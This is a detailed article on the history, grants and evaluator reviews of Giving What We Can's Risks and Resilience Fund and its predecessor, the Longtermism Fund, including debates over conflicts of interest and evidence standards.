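# The launch and design of Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund

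## How the fund grew out of the Longtermism Fund

The charity Giving What We Can runs the Risks and Resilience Fund, which pools donations to reduce global catastrophic risks. These are threats that could harm people worldwide, such as unsafe AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The charity announced the fund in November 2023, along with sister funds for human health and for animals, and first paid out money from it in early 2024. The fund normally passes donations to grantmakers the charity has assessed, which then choose the projects. Until 2026 these grantmakers were EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, and Longview Philanthropy, which ran the Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can had started the Emerging Challenges Fund in 2022 as the Longtermism Fund.

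The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 with Ord's wife, Bernadette Young. The charity asks people to promise part of their income to whichever organisations can use it best, and its main pledge is for at least 10%. Giving What We Can's *We’re a global community giving part of our income* lists 11,207 people who have taken that pledge and another 1,650 with a trial pledge, which starts at 1%. Pledgers choose where to give. To make the choice easier, Giving What We Can also runs a donation platform, a website where anyone can give to a range of charities and funds, and takes no fee. In 2025, 14% of pledgers' donations went to reducing global catastrophic risks, compared with 48% to human health and wellbeing.

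A pooled fund collects money from many donors and lets specialists decide who receives it. Giving What We Can's *Why we recommend using expert-led charitable funds* (2022) compares this to an actively managed investment fund. One argument for pooled funds is that a manager can ask how much money a charity still needs and what other donors are about to give it, which someone giving alone cannot easily find out. The manager can also time the payment to the need and check afterwards how the charity spent it. Giving What We Can thought most donors should give this way. It made exceptions for people with real expertise in a cause and for those who wanted to support something a fund cannot pay for, such as a political campaign.

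### A fund that newcomers could understand

The Longtermism Fund opened on 11 August 2022. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority today, and the fund mainly aimed to reduce risks that might cut that future short. In *Announcing the Longtermism Fund*, Townsend, Sim and colleagues (2022) presented it as a joint project of Giving What We Can and Longview Philanthropy, an organisation that advises major donors. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, explained that Giving What We Can had started the fund and then asked Longview to run the grantmaking because of Longview's reputation. Longview researched and chose the grants, while Giving What We Can wrote the launch announcement and the grant reports.

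The timing of the launch was related to MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, a case for longtermism written for general readers, which came out in the United States five days later. Giving What We Can's *August Newsletter 2022* (2022) featured both the fund and the book. Townsend and colleagues expected longtermism to reach many more people, who would then want to know what they could do about it. Some could change careers, but Townsend and colleagues thought donating would be the simplest option for most. Their best case was to follow the path of GiveWell, a charity evaluator known mainly for its work on global health, which by then moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year and had attracted more than a hundred thousand individual donors.

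The fund looked for organisations that met at least one of two criteria: they had a transparent case for their cost-effectiveness that most interested donors would understand, or they would benefit from having many small funders instead of one large one. For instance, a group that promotes longtermist ideas to the public might do better if the public funds it.

The first test separated the new fund from the Long-Term Future Fund, which already existed and was the most popular longtermist option among Giving What We Can's members. The Long-Term Future Fund made small and medium-sized grants, often to individual early-career researchers or new organisations. Outsiders needed a good deal of background to judge such grants, and the fund did not try to make them legible to the general public. Townsend and colleagues called it an excellent choice for donors with that background, but expected newer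 donors to prefer larger organisations whose work needed less explaining. Townsend understood that EA Funds staff had considered starting a "Legible Longtermism Fund" of their own but lacked the capacity.

On the day of the launch, Nuño Sempere commented that a fund that requires its grants to be easy to explain will miss the best opportunities if those are hard to explain. He suspected that the best ones did fall below the fund's bar for legibility. Another commenter, Linch, replied that skilled grantmakers would still recognise a great but obscure project and could forward it to someone else. An EA Funds staff member who posts as calebp added that such projects already had good sources of money. Townsend partly agreed with Sempere, conceding that some of the Long-Term Future Fund's smaller grants might well be more cost-effective than the new fund's typical grant. But he argued that the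 new fund would increase the total given to longtermist work and that some grantees would value a funder with broad public support. This is a more modest claim than that the fund would pick the best grants available, and it depends heavily on whether the fund attracted money that would not otherwise have gone to longtermist work.

### Nine grants in two rounds

According to the announcement, the fund would make grants about once a quarter, but it made only two rounds of grants in its first year, in December 2022 and August 2023.

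| Round | Recipient | Main use of the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | Graduate students and researchers in AI alignment | $70,000 |
| December 2022 | SecureBio | Research scientists, an air sanitisation trial, a policy unit | $60,000 |
| December 2022 | Rethink Priorities, General Longtermism Team | Research on existential risks | $30,000 |
| December 2022 | Council on Strategic Risks | Nuclear weapons policy work and fellowships | $15,000 |
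| August 2023 | ARC Evals (now METR) | Staff to test whether AI systems have catastrophic capabilities | $220,000 |
| August 2023 | Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, Harvard | Computing and students for research on how AI systems work internally | $110,000 |
| August 2023 | Nuclear Threat Initiative, biosecurity programme | A workshop on discouraging state biological weapons programmes | $100,000 |
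| August 2023 | Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics | Part of the salary of a director of research and administration | $80,000 |
| August 2023 | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Workshops on how a conflict might escalate to nuclear war | $52,000 |

The first round of grants totaled $175,000, nearly all of what 295 donors had given by then. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022), the report on that round, explains that Longview selected grants within the fund's scope from opportunities its general research for donors had already found, rather than searching for projects on the fund's behalf. Longview also deliberately spread the money across causes, because even expert grantmakers were unsure which of the major risks was the best use of an additional dollar. The launch announcement had named two of the four recipients, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Council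 on Strategic Risks, as examples of likely grantees.

The second round was more than three times as large, at $562,000. By then, 598 donors had given over $750,000, or roughly $1,250 each, according to Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund August 2023 Grants Report* (2023). One grant went toward an administrator's salary at the Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics. The salary was hard to cover because the center's funding came mainly from the US government and large foundations, which generally restricted it to direct research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative could spend its grant only on a project that was unlikely to go ahead without the money.

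Over the two rounds, AI work received $400,000 of the $737,000, or 54%. Biosecurity received a third and nuclear policy 9%. The remaining $30,000 went to Rethink Priorities, which Giving What We Can lists under the fund's second stated aim, promoting and improving longtermist ideas.

The schedule slipped more than once. After the first round, Giving What We Can planned to publish a report about every six months, but the next report took eight, and Giving What We Can apologised for the delay. It also withdrew its earlier statement that the first grants would go out in January 2023, which it had made before the checks on grantees and the grant agreements were finished.

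### November 2023: one fund renamed, another announced

In 2023 Giving What We Can began assessing evaluators, its term for organisations that recommend charities or make grants with the aim of maximising impact, to decide which of them to rely on. Longview's Longtermism Fund was an obvious candidate, which was awkward because Giving What We Can had conceived the fund and was still writing its publicity. Partway through the review, Giving What We Can gave up that role and Longview took full ownership. Giving What We Can says it did this to decide more impartially whether to recommend the fund. The fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund.

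Townsend said the handover made no material change to the grantmaking. The main difference was that Longview would now publish its own grant reports. The two tests for grantees stayed in place. Later descriptions of the fund give its purpose only as reducing risks, and no longer include promoting longtermist ideas. That aim had accounted for a single grant of $30,000, so dropping it had little effect on what the fund supported.

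On 27 November 2023, Giving What We Can announced three funds, one for each of its broad cause areas, including the Risks and Resilience Fund. The funds were meant to offer a single default to donors who did not want to choose between several recommended funds. According to Townsend, Giving What We Can sent all previous donors to the Longtermism Fund an update about the handover and the new name on 28 November. An earlier footnote, still in the same report, gives the planned date for that message as "around November 27".

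The Risks and Resilience Fund, which dates from November 2023, was separate from the Longtermism Fund but soon gave money to it. According to Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund*, the first grants went out in the first quarter of 2024, from the £15,807 and $111,248 the fund had received by the end of 2023. Half went to the Emerging Challenges Fund, as the Longtermism Fund was now called, and half to the Long-Term Future Fund. A second round in June and July 2024 divided £66,882 and $100,789 in the same way.

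### What happened to the Longtermism Fund's donors

The surviving evidence from 2023 suggests that Giving What We Can renamed the Longtermism Fund and gave notice of the change, with no sign that it moved anyone's donation into the Risks and Resilience Fund. Its announcement of 27 November, *GWWC's new recommendations and cause area funds* (2023), invited readers to set up a donation to one of the new funds and did not mention transferring existing donations. The old fund's public record continued under the new name. Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page is at the Longtermism Fund's former web address, and the charity's list of that fund's grants begins with the four from December 2022.

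Giving What We Can's entry in *EA Organization Updates December 2023* (2023), a monthly digest to which organisations submit their own news, covers the new recommendations, a fundraising match and some vacancies. In *January 2024 Newsletter*, Adams (2024) told readers about a new statistics page for pledgers and a simpler way to pay. The charity's own news in *February 2024 Newsletter* (Adams, 2024) was mostly about the completed fundraising match and hiring. None of these items sent to the wider community concerns a transfer of Longtermism Fund donors.

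A monthly donation set up in 2022 probably continued to go to the same fund, now called the Emerging Challenges Fund, but this is an inference. Townsend noted that the update of 28 November went out but did not reproduce it, so we don't know whether it mentioned the Risks and Resilience Fund or recurring payments, or invited donors to switch. There is also no published count of people who moved from one fund to the other of their own accord.

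The question of what would happen to recurring donations came up again in 2026, when Longview closed the Emerging Challenges Fund, saying that its strength lay in advising major donors. This time more people were involved, and there was no renamed successor fund to receive their recurring donations. Longview Philanthropy's closure notice, *Emerging Challenges Fund*, reports more than 2,000 donors and more than $3.5 million in grants since August 2022. Longview stopped accepting new donations, but those already in progress would count towards a final grant round if they reached Giving What We Can by 30 September 2026. Giving What We Can was to contact anyone with a recurring donation through it about next steps.

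Longview suggested the Risks and Resilience Fund to donors who wanted to keep supporting similar work, though it added that it had not evaluated that fund in depth. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that donations received before October 2026 would still go to the Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which was also closing, for their last rounds of grants. A donor who switched in September would therefore still have given partly to the Emerging Challenges Fund, which they had just left. From October, the use of donations depended on new evaluator reviews, and Giving What We Can expected to hold at least part of the money until it had finished a set of them in early 2027.

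Longview addressed its suggestion to people who "would like to keep supporting this kind of work", which implies that each donor could choose whether to move to the other fund. There is no record of what Giving What We Can then wrote to its recurring donors, or of whether the payments of those who did not reply lapsed or went elsewhere.

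## Giving What We Can's case for a default fund that relies on evaluators

Giving What We Can created its cause-area funds partly to spare donors from choosing among the several top-rated funds it had been recommending in each area. Donors often did not know how to choose, according to Giving What We Can's short explanation of the new funds. For global catastrophic risks, the recommended funds were the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund, so donors had to weigh small grants to little-known researchers against larger grants to established organisations, with little evidence about the results of either.

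The recommendations also changed. When Giving What We Can stopped recommending a fund, anyone giving to it monthly had to notice and redirect the payment themselves. In its launch announcement, Giving What We Can said the new funds would solve both problems. Donors would pick a cause area once, and the research team would move the money whenever its view of the evaluators changed.

When Giving What We Can (2023) published its team's donation plans, one staff member was about to revise their will before the birth of a child. They expected to leave money to a mix of the new funds, which seemed much more likely to stay effective over the years than any specific charity. A bequest may not take effect for decades, and by then the donor can't change it. The worry about specific charities was fair, since both of the Risks and Resilience Fund's original recipients announced their closure within three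 years.

Giving What We Can's *How do I choose among these charities and funds* adds that many people in its community at first gave nothing because they could not decide where to give. Without a default fund, these people would not have donated, so the fund could do a lot of good even if a well-informed donor could have found something slightly better. Giving What We Can does not say how many people were in this position, or how many of them started giving once the funds existed.

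EA Funds already offered donors a fund each for global health, animals and the long-term future. A commenter on Giving What We Can's launch post asked why these were not enough. Sjir Hoeijmakers of the research team replied that EA Funds generally granted only to organisations that applied to it, and relied on a limited set of expert grantmakers. The new funds would take no applications and would eventually draw on nearly all evaluators. The Risks and Resilience Fund, for instance, used Longview's research, which EA Funds did not. This argument partly depended on future plans, since the fund started with only two evaluators, one of which was EA Funds.

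### Why there were three funds

Giving What We Can's *Our Research & Approach* takes no view on which of the recommended cause areas has the most impact, because the answer depends so much on a donor's values. This is a reason not to combine all causes in a single fund, even though that would have been simpler still.

In *AMA*, Hoeijmakers, Alana HF and Townsend (2023) took questions from the public around the launch. Townsend explained that the team tried to recommend whatever was most cost-effective under a particular worldview, meaning a donor's moral and factual assumptions. It prioritised worldviews that it found more plausible and that fitted its general approach of considering outcomes somewhat impartially and relying on evidence. The health fund, for example, suits someone who puts people before animals and is sceptical of highly theoretical accounts of how a charity will achieve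 results.

A donor with those assumptions might well avoid the Risks and Resilience Fund. Giving What We Can's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* describes the area as the least tractable of those it recommends, with weaker evidence than the others. Nobody can test whether a project prevented a catastrophe that has not happened. Some donors also care less about future people than about those alive now, or doubt that the future will be especially large or good.

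One questioner, Vasco Grilo, asked what the team would say to someone with $1 million who had no preferred cause and wanted to defer completely. Townsend said it would probably suggest splitting the money equally among the three funds. Giving What We Can's *All Causes Bundle* lets donors give to all three at once, in equal parts or in percentages they set. Townsend conceded that equal thirds were not the best response to moral uncertainty. An allocation modelled on a bargain between worldviews, with concessions on what matters least under each, could be better by the standards of every worldview, but the team had not tried to work one out.

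The suggested split into equal thirds isn't neutral either, because an undecided donor who follows it gives global catastrophic risks more than twice the share that pledgers as a group gave them in 2025.

Grilo also asked whether the team was confident that EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund was less than ten times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. Townsend said the team was not, because the answer depended on how one valued animals compared with humans. The team kept recommending GiveWell's charities because it considered the worldviews behind them plausible enough. Townsend acknowledged that the team had no strong justification for how it decided which worldviews were plausible enough. He called this "a subjective judgement", informed by other organisations' research on which causes matter most, and said his answer was not particularly satisfying.

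Only two people were then working directly on the recommendations. Grilo worried that habit might influence them, because between 2020 and 2022 pledgers had given about nine times as much to human wellbeing as to animal welfare. A charity with such donors might hesitate to tell them that their favourite cause was weaker. Townsend agreed that the team should watch for this.

Townsend himself preferred the Risks and Resilience Fund and said he would probably give everything to it if he were donating that day, so the team's structure did not simply copy his own ranking of causes. He explained in the staff donation plans that in practice he was mostly saving his donations for unusual opportunities that other funders might neglect, and would turn to the cause-area funds if he found none after another year or so. This is consistent with the case for the funds, which were for people who did not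 want to search. He did not explain in the question session how a donor could tell which worldviews deserve a fund.

### The first payments

Giving What We Can's three funds started with different arrangements. The *Global Health and Wellbeing Fund* relied on one evaluator, GiveWell, and paid its whole first balance into GiveWell's All Grants Fund, which can support projects riskier than GiveWell's top charities. According to the *Effective Animal Advocacy Fund* page, half of that fund's first balance went to a grantmaker and half to The Humane League, a charity, for its campaigns to persuade companies to stop using eggs from caged hens.

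| Fund | First balance | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Global Health and Wellbeing Fund | £36,861.83 and $109,467.43 | GiveWell's All Grants Fund |
| Effective Animal Advocacy Fund | £8,120.28 and $80,221.88 | Half to EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund, half to The Humane League's corporate campaigns |
| Risks and Resilience Fund | £15,807.14 and $111,248.24 | Half to the Long-Term Future Fund, half to the Emerging Challenges Fund |

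These balances cover only about five weeks, from the launch to the end of 2023. The Risks and Resilience Fund received slightly more in dollars than the health fund but less than half as much in pounds.

### From a donor to a project

Donors pay through the platform. Bank transfers are free, but card and direct debit payments carry a fee. According to Giving What We Can's *What fees are charged on donations?*, the payment companies set this fee. The money goes to a funding partner, a registered charity that runs Giving What We Can's activities in a particular country. Giving What We Can says its partners usually follow the donor's chosen allocation but must legally keep the final say. If a programme closes or sanctions block a payment, the partner and Giving What We Can look for a comparable project.

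The donation then joins others made to the same fund. According to Giving What We Can's *How do I know that my donations are making it to the intended programs?*, the charity now generally finalises each quarter's balance and pays it out in the next quarter. A balance below 25,000 pounds, dollars or euros rolls over to the following round, but every programme is paid at least once a year.

In the first round, Giving What We Can split the fund's balance equally between the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund, based on its 2023 evaluator reviews. Each received £7,903.57 and $55,624.12. Ignoring payment fees, $50 of a $100 donation made in December 2023 therefore went to each. If today's minimum had applied, Giving What We Can would normally have held the pounds for another round.

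The managers of the two recipient funds then chose the projects. Longview told Giving What We Can that it usually made grants twice a year and that its next round would probably fall between June and August 2024. The half of a December donation that went to Longview could therefore wait six months or more before reaching a project.

The Long-Term Future Fund gave three examples of its recent grants:

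- $6,000 for a one-month literature review on in-context learning, in which an AI model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and what this means for AI safety
- $62,150 for work on debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems, using simple mathematics problems
- $27,450 for a former chief technology officer of a biosecurity startup to spend three months researching neglected areas, with the aim of founding an organisation

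All of these grants predate the new money, so donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund did not pay for them, but they show the kind of work the Long-Term Future Fund tended to support. For scale, the dollar half of the first balance would not quite have covered the debate project.

### The grants the rules allow

Splitting the money between two other funds was a choice within wider rules. Giving What We Can allows the Risks and Resilience Fund to make three kinds of grant:

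- **To a fund run by an evaluator the research team has assessed.** Giving What We Can describes this as the most common kind, and every payment it lists up to July 2026 belongs here.
- **To a charity or project that an assessed evaluator recommends.** The example is a grant to METR, the AI testing group, on Longview's recommendation.
- **To a charity or project that the research team itself has reason to think is highly impactful.** No assessed evaluator has to recommend it, but Giving What We Can expects such grants to be rare because its researchers generally assess evaluators and not projects.

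The animal fund's payments to The Humane League illustrate what a direct choice might involve. Animal Charity Evaluators recommended the charity, but Giving What We Can did not find the evaluator's case strong enough to rely on alone. Giving What We Can therefore also drew on a 2018 evaluation by Founders Pledge, a 2019 review by Rethink Priorities and a referral from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, according to a passage of its review that Grilo quoted in the question session. It had not evaluated The Humane League's work itself or compared it with other charities, and it expected the current campaigns to be less cost-effective than those of 2016 and 2017, which the older reports covered. The team still considered this the most justifiable charity recommendation it could make in the time it had.

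The Risks and Resilience Fund may also use this power. If Giving What We Can finds no evaluators to rely on in the reviews planned for early 2027, it expects its research team to choose recipients directly, in consultation with various experts, until it finds suitable evaluators.

### How Giving What We Can presented the fund

On the fund's page, Giving What We Can suggests the fund to people who care about protecting current and future generations, want a chance of making an enormous difference and would like to rely on vetted grantmakers. It warns that the fund takes a "hits-based" approach, accepting that many grants may achieve little in the hope that a few achieve a great deal. The main reason it gives against donating is that its research team has assessed only some evaluators, so another one may suit a donor's values better. It encourages donors who want to choose for themselves to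 read its evaluator reports, which contain information that most donors could not get on their own.

According to the page, the fund's projects aim to help people living today as well as the long-term future. Donors can want fewer pandemics without being longtermists, which the old name "Longtermism Fund" had made harder to see. Giving What We Can does not seem to have explained the name "Risks and Resilience". The closest explanation is a sentence in *Reducing global catastrophic risks* that describes most work in the area as preventing catastrophes and "making our world more resilient". The charity had renamed that page from "Safeguarding the long-term future" to better reflect the causes and organisations it now recommended.

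In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, Barnes listed the fund's name as one of several signs that organisations were talking less about longtermism and more about global catastrophic risks. He thought this shift might attract more resources to longtermist causes, but might also reduce longtermist work on anything other than those risks and make the community reason less well.

Giving What We Can's website presented the fund as an option for undecided donors. In 2025, its *Donation platform* listed ten recommended charities and funds first, then the cause-area funds under the heading "Can't decide?", and finally the supported programmes, which are available on the platform without being recommended. The 2026 version kept this order. This placement is somewhat inconsistent with the fund page, where Giving What We Can calls its funds a great choice for most donors.

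A donation to the fund counts towards a giver's pledge like any other. Giving What We Can's *Can I report donations to any charity using the Pledge Dashboard?* explains that pledgers may give to whatever they sincerely believe is among the most effective ways to improve lives. Donations through the platform appear in their records automatically. The charity's newsletter *April news* (2025) opened with the risks of advanced AI and suggested the fund alongside individual programmes. It also reminded readers that malaria charities needed money after recent aid cuts.

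The 2026 appeal to viewers of Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that makes animated explainers, was much less cautious. Giving What We Can's *You can help reduce the greatest risks to humanity* told them that its researchers had "vetted the best giving options in this area" and that they would "never have to track the field yourself". In the 2023 question session, Townsend had explained that the team avoided claims like the first one because there were evaluators it had not examined, so it could accurately claim only to use the best evaluators it knew of and had looked into. The appeal also named stable totalitarianism, a repressive regime that could last indefinitely, as one of four great risks, but it listed only work on AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons as supported by donations.

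## Whether the evaluator reviews could support the recommendation

The evaluator reviews behind the fund date from late 2023. Giving What We Can says it had previously chosen evaluators by their reputation and by whether their stated approach seemed to suit its donors. It wanted a better basis for the choice, and nobody else was independently checking the evaluators' work.

The research team picked six evaluators, two in each cause area so that it could compare them. It gave priority to those that its donors already supported or that it already relied on. It also asked 16 organisations that raise money for effective charities which reviews would help them most. Six of these organisations named Longview as an evaluator they might defer to after a favourable review. Only the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on wellbeing, got more mentions. The team chose the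 Long-Term Future Fund largely because Giving What We Can's donors had given so much to it.

Each review took about 10 researcher-days on average, or one working week for two people, and much of that time went to planning, internal discussion and correspondence. The researchers started from a general list of questions, asked the evaluator for documents, and then narrowed the list to the few questions whose answers would settle their decision. They showed these questions to the evaluator for comment and stopped once they felt able to justify a conclusion. They never finished the review of the Happier Lives Institute because they thought the likely benefit did not justify the remaining work.

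### A bar that depends on the alternatives

At first the team asked whether an evaluator reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities under some plausible worldview. External reviewers objected that no evaluator could claim this. Townsend explained that the team had meant only that none of the options it had evaluated was clearly better in expectation.

How hard this standard is to meet depends on the alternatives. In the question session at the launch, Townsend said that an evaluator's picks might be the best available even if the team was not particularly impressed by the evaluator's work. Giving What We Can gave the example of the only evaluator in a cause area, which might pass by doing well enough that giving through it was still some donors' best option.

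Few evaluators competed for donors in global catastrophic risks. Townsend's report names several other funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but as far as he knew, only one of them, Manifund, took money from ordinary donors. He did not count Manifund as an expert evaluator because it is a platform through which people fund projects themselves. The only remaining alternative was Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which the team had not reviewed and hoped to look at the following year.

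The finding that no option was clearly better therefore came from comparing two funds without examining a third. That supports Townsend's carefully worded recommendation, but not the bolder appeal made later to YouTube viewers.

### What the reviewers saw of Longview's work

The reviewers had some private information on every grant the Emerging Challenges Fund had made. For several grants, they could read almost all of Longview's internal case for the grant. For the rest, they saw what Longview had told donors, which generally covered fewer considerations. Longview also showed them its internal procedures, an annotated list of its advisers, and some or all of the reasoning behind six other grants or grant investigations.

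They looked at these other grants because of fungibility, where a donation to a project leads another funder to give it less and spend the money elsewhere. Longview said openly that many of the fund's grants went to projects that someone else, such as one of the wealthy donors it advised, would otherwise have funded. A donation to the fund might then mostly free up money for Longview's other grants, so those had to be good too.

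How well Longview coordinated with other funders also mattered. The reviewers found many references to such coordination, including cases where Longview and another funder had agreed how much each would give, but Townsend cautioned that they had not directly checked detailed examples. And if the funder that saved money was Open Philanthropy, the quality of Longview's grants is little evidence of where that money went next, and Giving What We Can had not evaluated Open Philanthropy.

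Townsend described two grants without naming the recipients. The first came from the fund itself, after another funder referred the project to Longview. Longview consulted two independent advisers, whom Townsend considered about as well qualified as anyone he could think of, and spoke to the project's previous funder. Longview also planned a follow-up and made part of the money conditional on the first year's performance. The reviewers looked for missing considerations and faulty inferences and found nothing significant. However, the grant was in a technical field they did not know, so they had to rely on Longview and its advisers for most of the key premises.

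The other grant was several years old and had not come from the fund. This time the reviewers knew the grantee and could look at what had happened since. Several funders had wanted to support it, which can lead each to hold back in the hope that another will pay. Longview had calculated its contribution to avoid this, but blacked out the calculation in the documents it shared. It praised the track records of the people involved and made no negative points, which the reviewers thought a little one-sided. Longview had also made forecasts about the grantee but never fully checked them. The reviewers checked them against public information and found that the grantee had met or exceeded them. Townsend describes no other comparison of predictions with results, so none covers a grant from the fund.

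Overall, the reviewers were impressed. Longview had a larger network than they had expected, and used it to find projects and, in one case, to help create an organisation. It wrote down the case for and against a grant, then ranked the available grants and funded those at the top. The reviewers saw only one project that Longview had examined thoroughly and turned down, so they knew less about how it rejected projects.

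The reviewers also found that some investigations were much thinner than others. In at least one, Longview had barely discussed how large the grant should be. Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them later only if it renewed the grant. Unlike several other evaluators, including the Long-Term Future Fund, it had no fixed measure of benefit and no set threshold for funding. The reviewers accepted Longview's argument that it made few enough grants to compare them directly and that maintaining a threshold would take time away from investigating them.

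One criticism was that Giving What We Can had written the fund's public grant reports without the possible downsides that Longview's internal documents almost always discussed. A donor who read only the public reports would have had a more favorable view of the grants than Longview did.

### Good applicants and thin notes at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund got a recommendation for somewhat different reasons. According to Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, it had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them. It could also use a lot more money, which made it more likely that an extra donation would pay for something worthwhile.

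The reviewers wanted the Long-Term Future Fund to keep more and better records of its reasoning and to answer applicants sooner. They mostly blamed a surge in applications that the fund had struggled to keep up with. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, had described the same problem in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). She reported that the fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, that it could no longer reliably answer urgent applications in time, and that a few applicants waited a very long time for a decision. She thought this had mostly hurt applicants, and she had no particular reason to believe that the grants themselves had got worse.

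Two reviewers couldn't follow up hundreds of small grants in a week, so they depended on what the fund's managers had written at the time. Where the managers had written little, the reviewers had to infer more from the quality of the applicants and the general process.

Outsiders had even less information. A commenter on Giving What We Can's announcement pointed out that the fund published its reasoning for only a tiny minority of grants and hardly ever reported what they had achieved. The commenter thought Longview had a more solid process and could probably publish more about its own grants without much extra work.

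### Why each fund got half

The reviewers found no clear, justifiable reason for a donor's next dollar to go to one fund over the other. But they listed differences between the funds so donors with firm views could choose for themselves.

| | Emerging Challenges Fund | Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | Smaller share of grants | Larger share of grants |
| Usual recipients | Larger organisations, for a project, new staff or other costs | Individuals and newer or smaller projects |
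| Grantmaking process | Less room for improvement | More room for improvement |
| Time spent on each grant | More, on fewer and larger grants | Less, on many small grants |
| Chance of displacing another funder | Higher | Lower |

Townsend was careful not to conclude from Longview's better process that it made better grants. That seems right, because even a thoroughly investigated grant adds little if someone else would have paid anyway, and a hurried investigation may still find a researcher whom nobody else would fund. Once he knew both funds better, he no longer suspected that some of the Long-Term Future Fund's smaller grants were the more cost-effective ones.

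Size was not a reason to favour either fund. Both had shown they could grant millions of dollars a year, and Townsend did not expect money from the Risks and Resilience Fund to use up their good grant opportunities. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) reported making about 250 grants worth roughly $10 million in 2022, so its half of the first payment was less than 1% of that amount. Townsend said the team might reconsider if the new fund supplied a large part of either recipient's budget.

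The equal split reflects the lack of a finding that either fund was better. In animal welfare, the team had found that EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund did slightly better than a grant programme run by Animal Charity Evaluators on several indicators of marginal cost-effectiveness, meaning the good done by the next dollar, so it recommended only the Animal Welfare Fund. It couldn't make a similar comparison in global catastrophic risks, where experts often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm, much of the work is new, and there are no agreed measures of success.

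If both funds look equally good and neither is close to running out of projects, dividing the money does no more expected good than giving it all to one of them, but it protects donors from putting everything into the one that turns out worse. The split was to last until the next evaluation, but neither fund was evaluated again.

### Reviewing its own fund and its sister projects

Near the top of his report, Townsend disclosed that Giving What We Can had helped create the Emerging Challenges Fund. The charity had no role in the fund after handing it over to Longview, but it still had an interest in having founded a good one. Townsend recommended the fund partly because its scope suited the Risks and Resilience Fund. The two were almost certain to match, because Giving What We Can had wanted both to be a default for a wide range of donors. Townsend pointed out this overlap himself but still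 thought it counted in the fund's favour.

Giving What We Can and EA Funds were also both projects of Effective Ventures, a charity that was the legal home of several projects. Townsend's report discloses that Longview was too. Giving What We Can was therefore recommending two funds from its own legal entity.

Giving What We Can had faced this criticism before. Replying to *Bad Omens in Current EA Governance*, a critical forum post, the charity said that its website disclosed its conflicts of interest with Longview and EA Funds, which were then two of the five evaluators it trusted. It added that its close ties to other organisations in the field often made conflicts difficult to avoid, and that it wanted to do better the next year.

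In the discussion under Giving What We Can's launch post for the cause-area funds, a forum user called Andrew asked what would happen if the research team decided that another grantmaker within Effective Ventures was spending its money badly. Hoeijmakers replied that the projects had separate management and spoke on their own behalf. He said he was under no pressure to recommend EA Funds, and that the team did not currently recommend two of EA Funds' other funds. He acknowledged the conflict and hoped the reports showed that the team was "not holding back" in its criticism. He added that this was his own understanding and that he was not speaking for Effective Ventures.

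His example is weaker than it sounds, because the team had not yet reviewed those two funds. The team recommended all three Effective Ventures funds that it did review. Of the three outside evaluators, only GiveWell did as well. The team did not finish reviewing the Happier Lives Institute, and it declined to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators, apart from its support for The Humane League. Six cases are far too few to show favouritism, and the team gave detailed reasons for its decisions. But it had not yet had to reject a sister project, which was the situation Andrew was asking about.

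Some evidence suggests independence. Three outsiders commented on a draft of the Longview report, including two from Founders Pledge, which ran a rival fund. After the reports came out, a commenter named Peter wrote that he had wrongly expected a rubber stamp. The legal tie was also due to end. EV UK (2024), the British arm of Effective Ventures, reported that its trustees had decided in November 2023 to turn all its projects into independent organisations over the next one to two years.

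### Whether donors knew how weak the evidence was

*Review of Past Grants* (Nicolae, June 2024) looked into what some of EA Funds' grants had produced. Its main example was $100,000 that the Long-Term Future Fund had given a small company in July 2022 to make and market a video game meant to explain the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, Nicolae could find no trace of the game. Nicolae thought many donors did not know how the fund was using their money and expected it to analyse its grants as rigorously as GiveWell does.

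The manager who had assessed the grant replied that he probably would not make it again. He had approved it when money was abundant and good projects were hard to find, and he said that most early ventures of this kind fail. In his comment on *Review of Past Grants*, he told donors not to expect analysis like GiveWell's from anyone funding work on the long-term future, because "such analysis does not exist". He said donors who wanted it should give to global health charities instead, though he thought their money would do far less good there. Another of the fund's managers pointed out that its average grant was about $40,000 while GiveWell's was over $5 million, so the fund could not put as much work into each one.

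A forum user called Huw raised the matter with Giving What We Can in December 2024. He had assumed the Long-Term Future Fund was at least comparable to GiveWell until he looked into the fund's grants, partly because Giving What We Can usually recommended the two side by side. He suspected that standards differed between cause areas and that a lower standard meant a higher risk of waste or even fraud. He thought Giving What We Can's messages did not fully convey the difference, so donors would struggle to see it.

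Huw could compare this with the team's decision that year to turn down Founders Pledge's global health fund. The team checked the cost estimates behind three grants and found so many errors and poorly supported assumptions that it could not be confident the fund met its own target of doing ten times as much good as giving poor people cash. According to Giving What We Can's *GWWC’s 2024 evaluations of evaluators*, the team could not justifiably conclude that the fund was competitive with GiveWell, partly because of uncertainty about staff changes.

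The research director of Founders Pledge doubted that any organisation except GiveWell could pass such a test. Aidan, from the research team, answered that a fund could pass without GiveWell's level of certainty, and that rougher estimates were fine if they were based on cautious assumptions.

The team formally held health funds and risk funds to the same standard, asking whether donors had a clearly better option. But a new health fund had to compare well with GiveWell, while the two risk funds were compared only with each other. A health fund could therefore fail because its numbers were poorly supported, while the Long-Term Future Fund could pass with poorly recorded reasoning.

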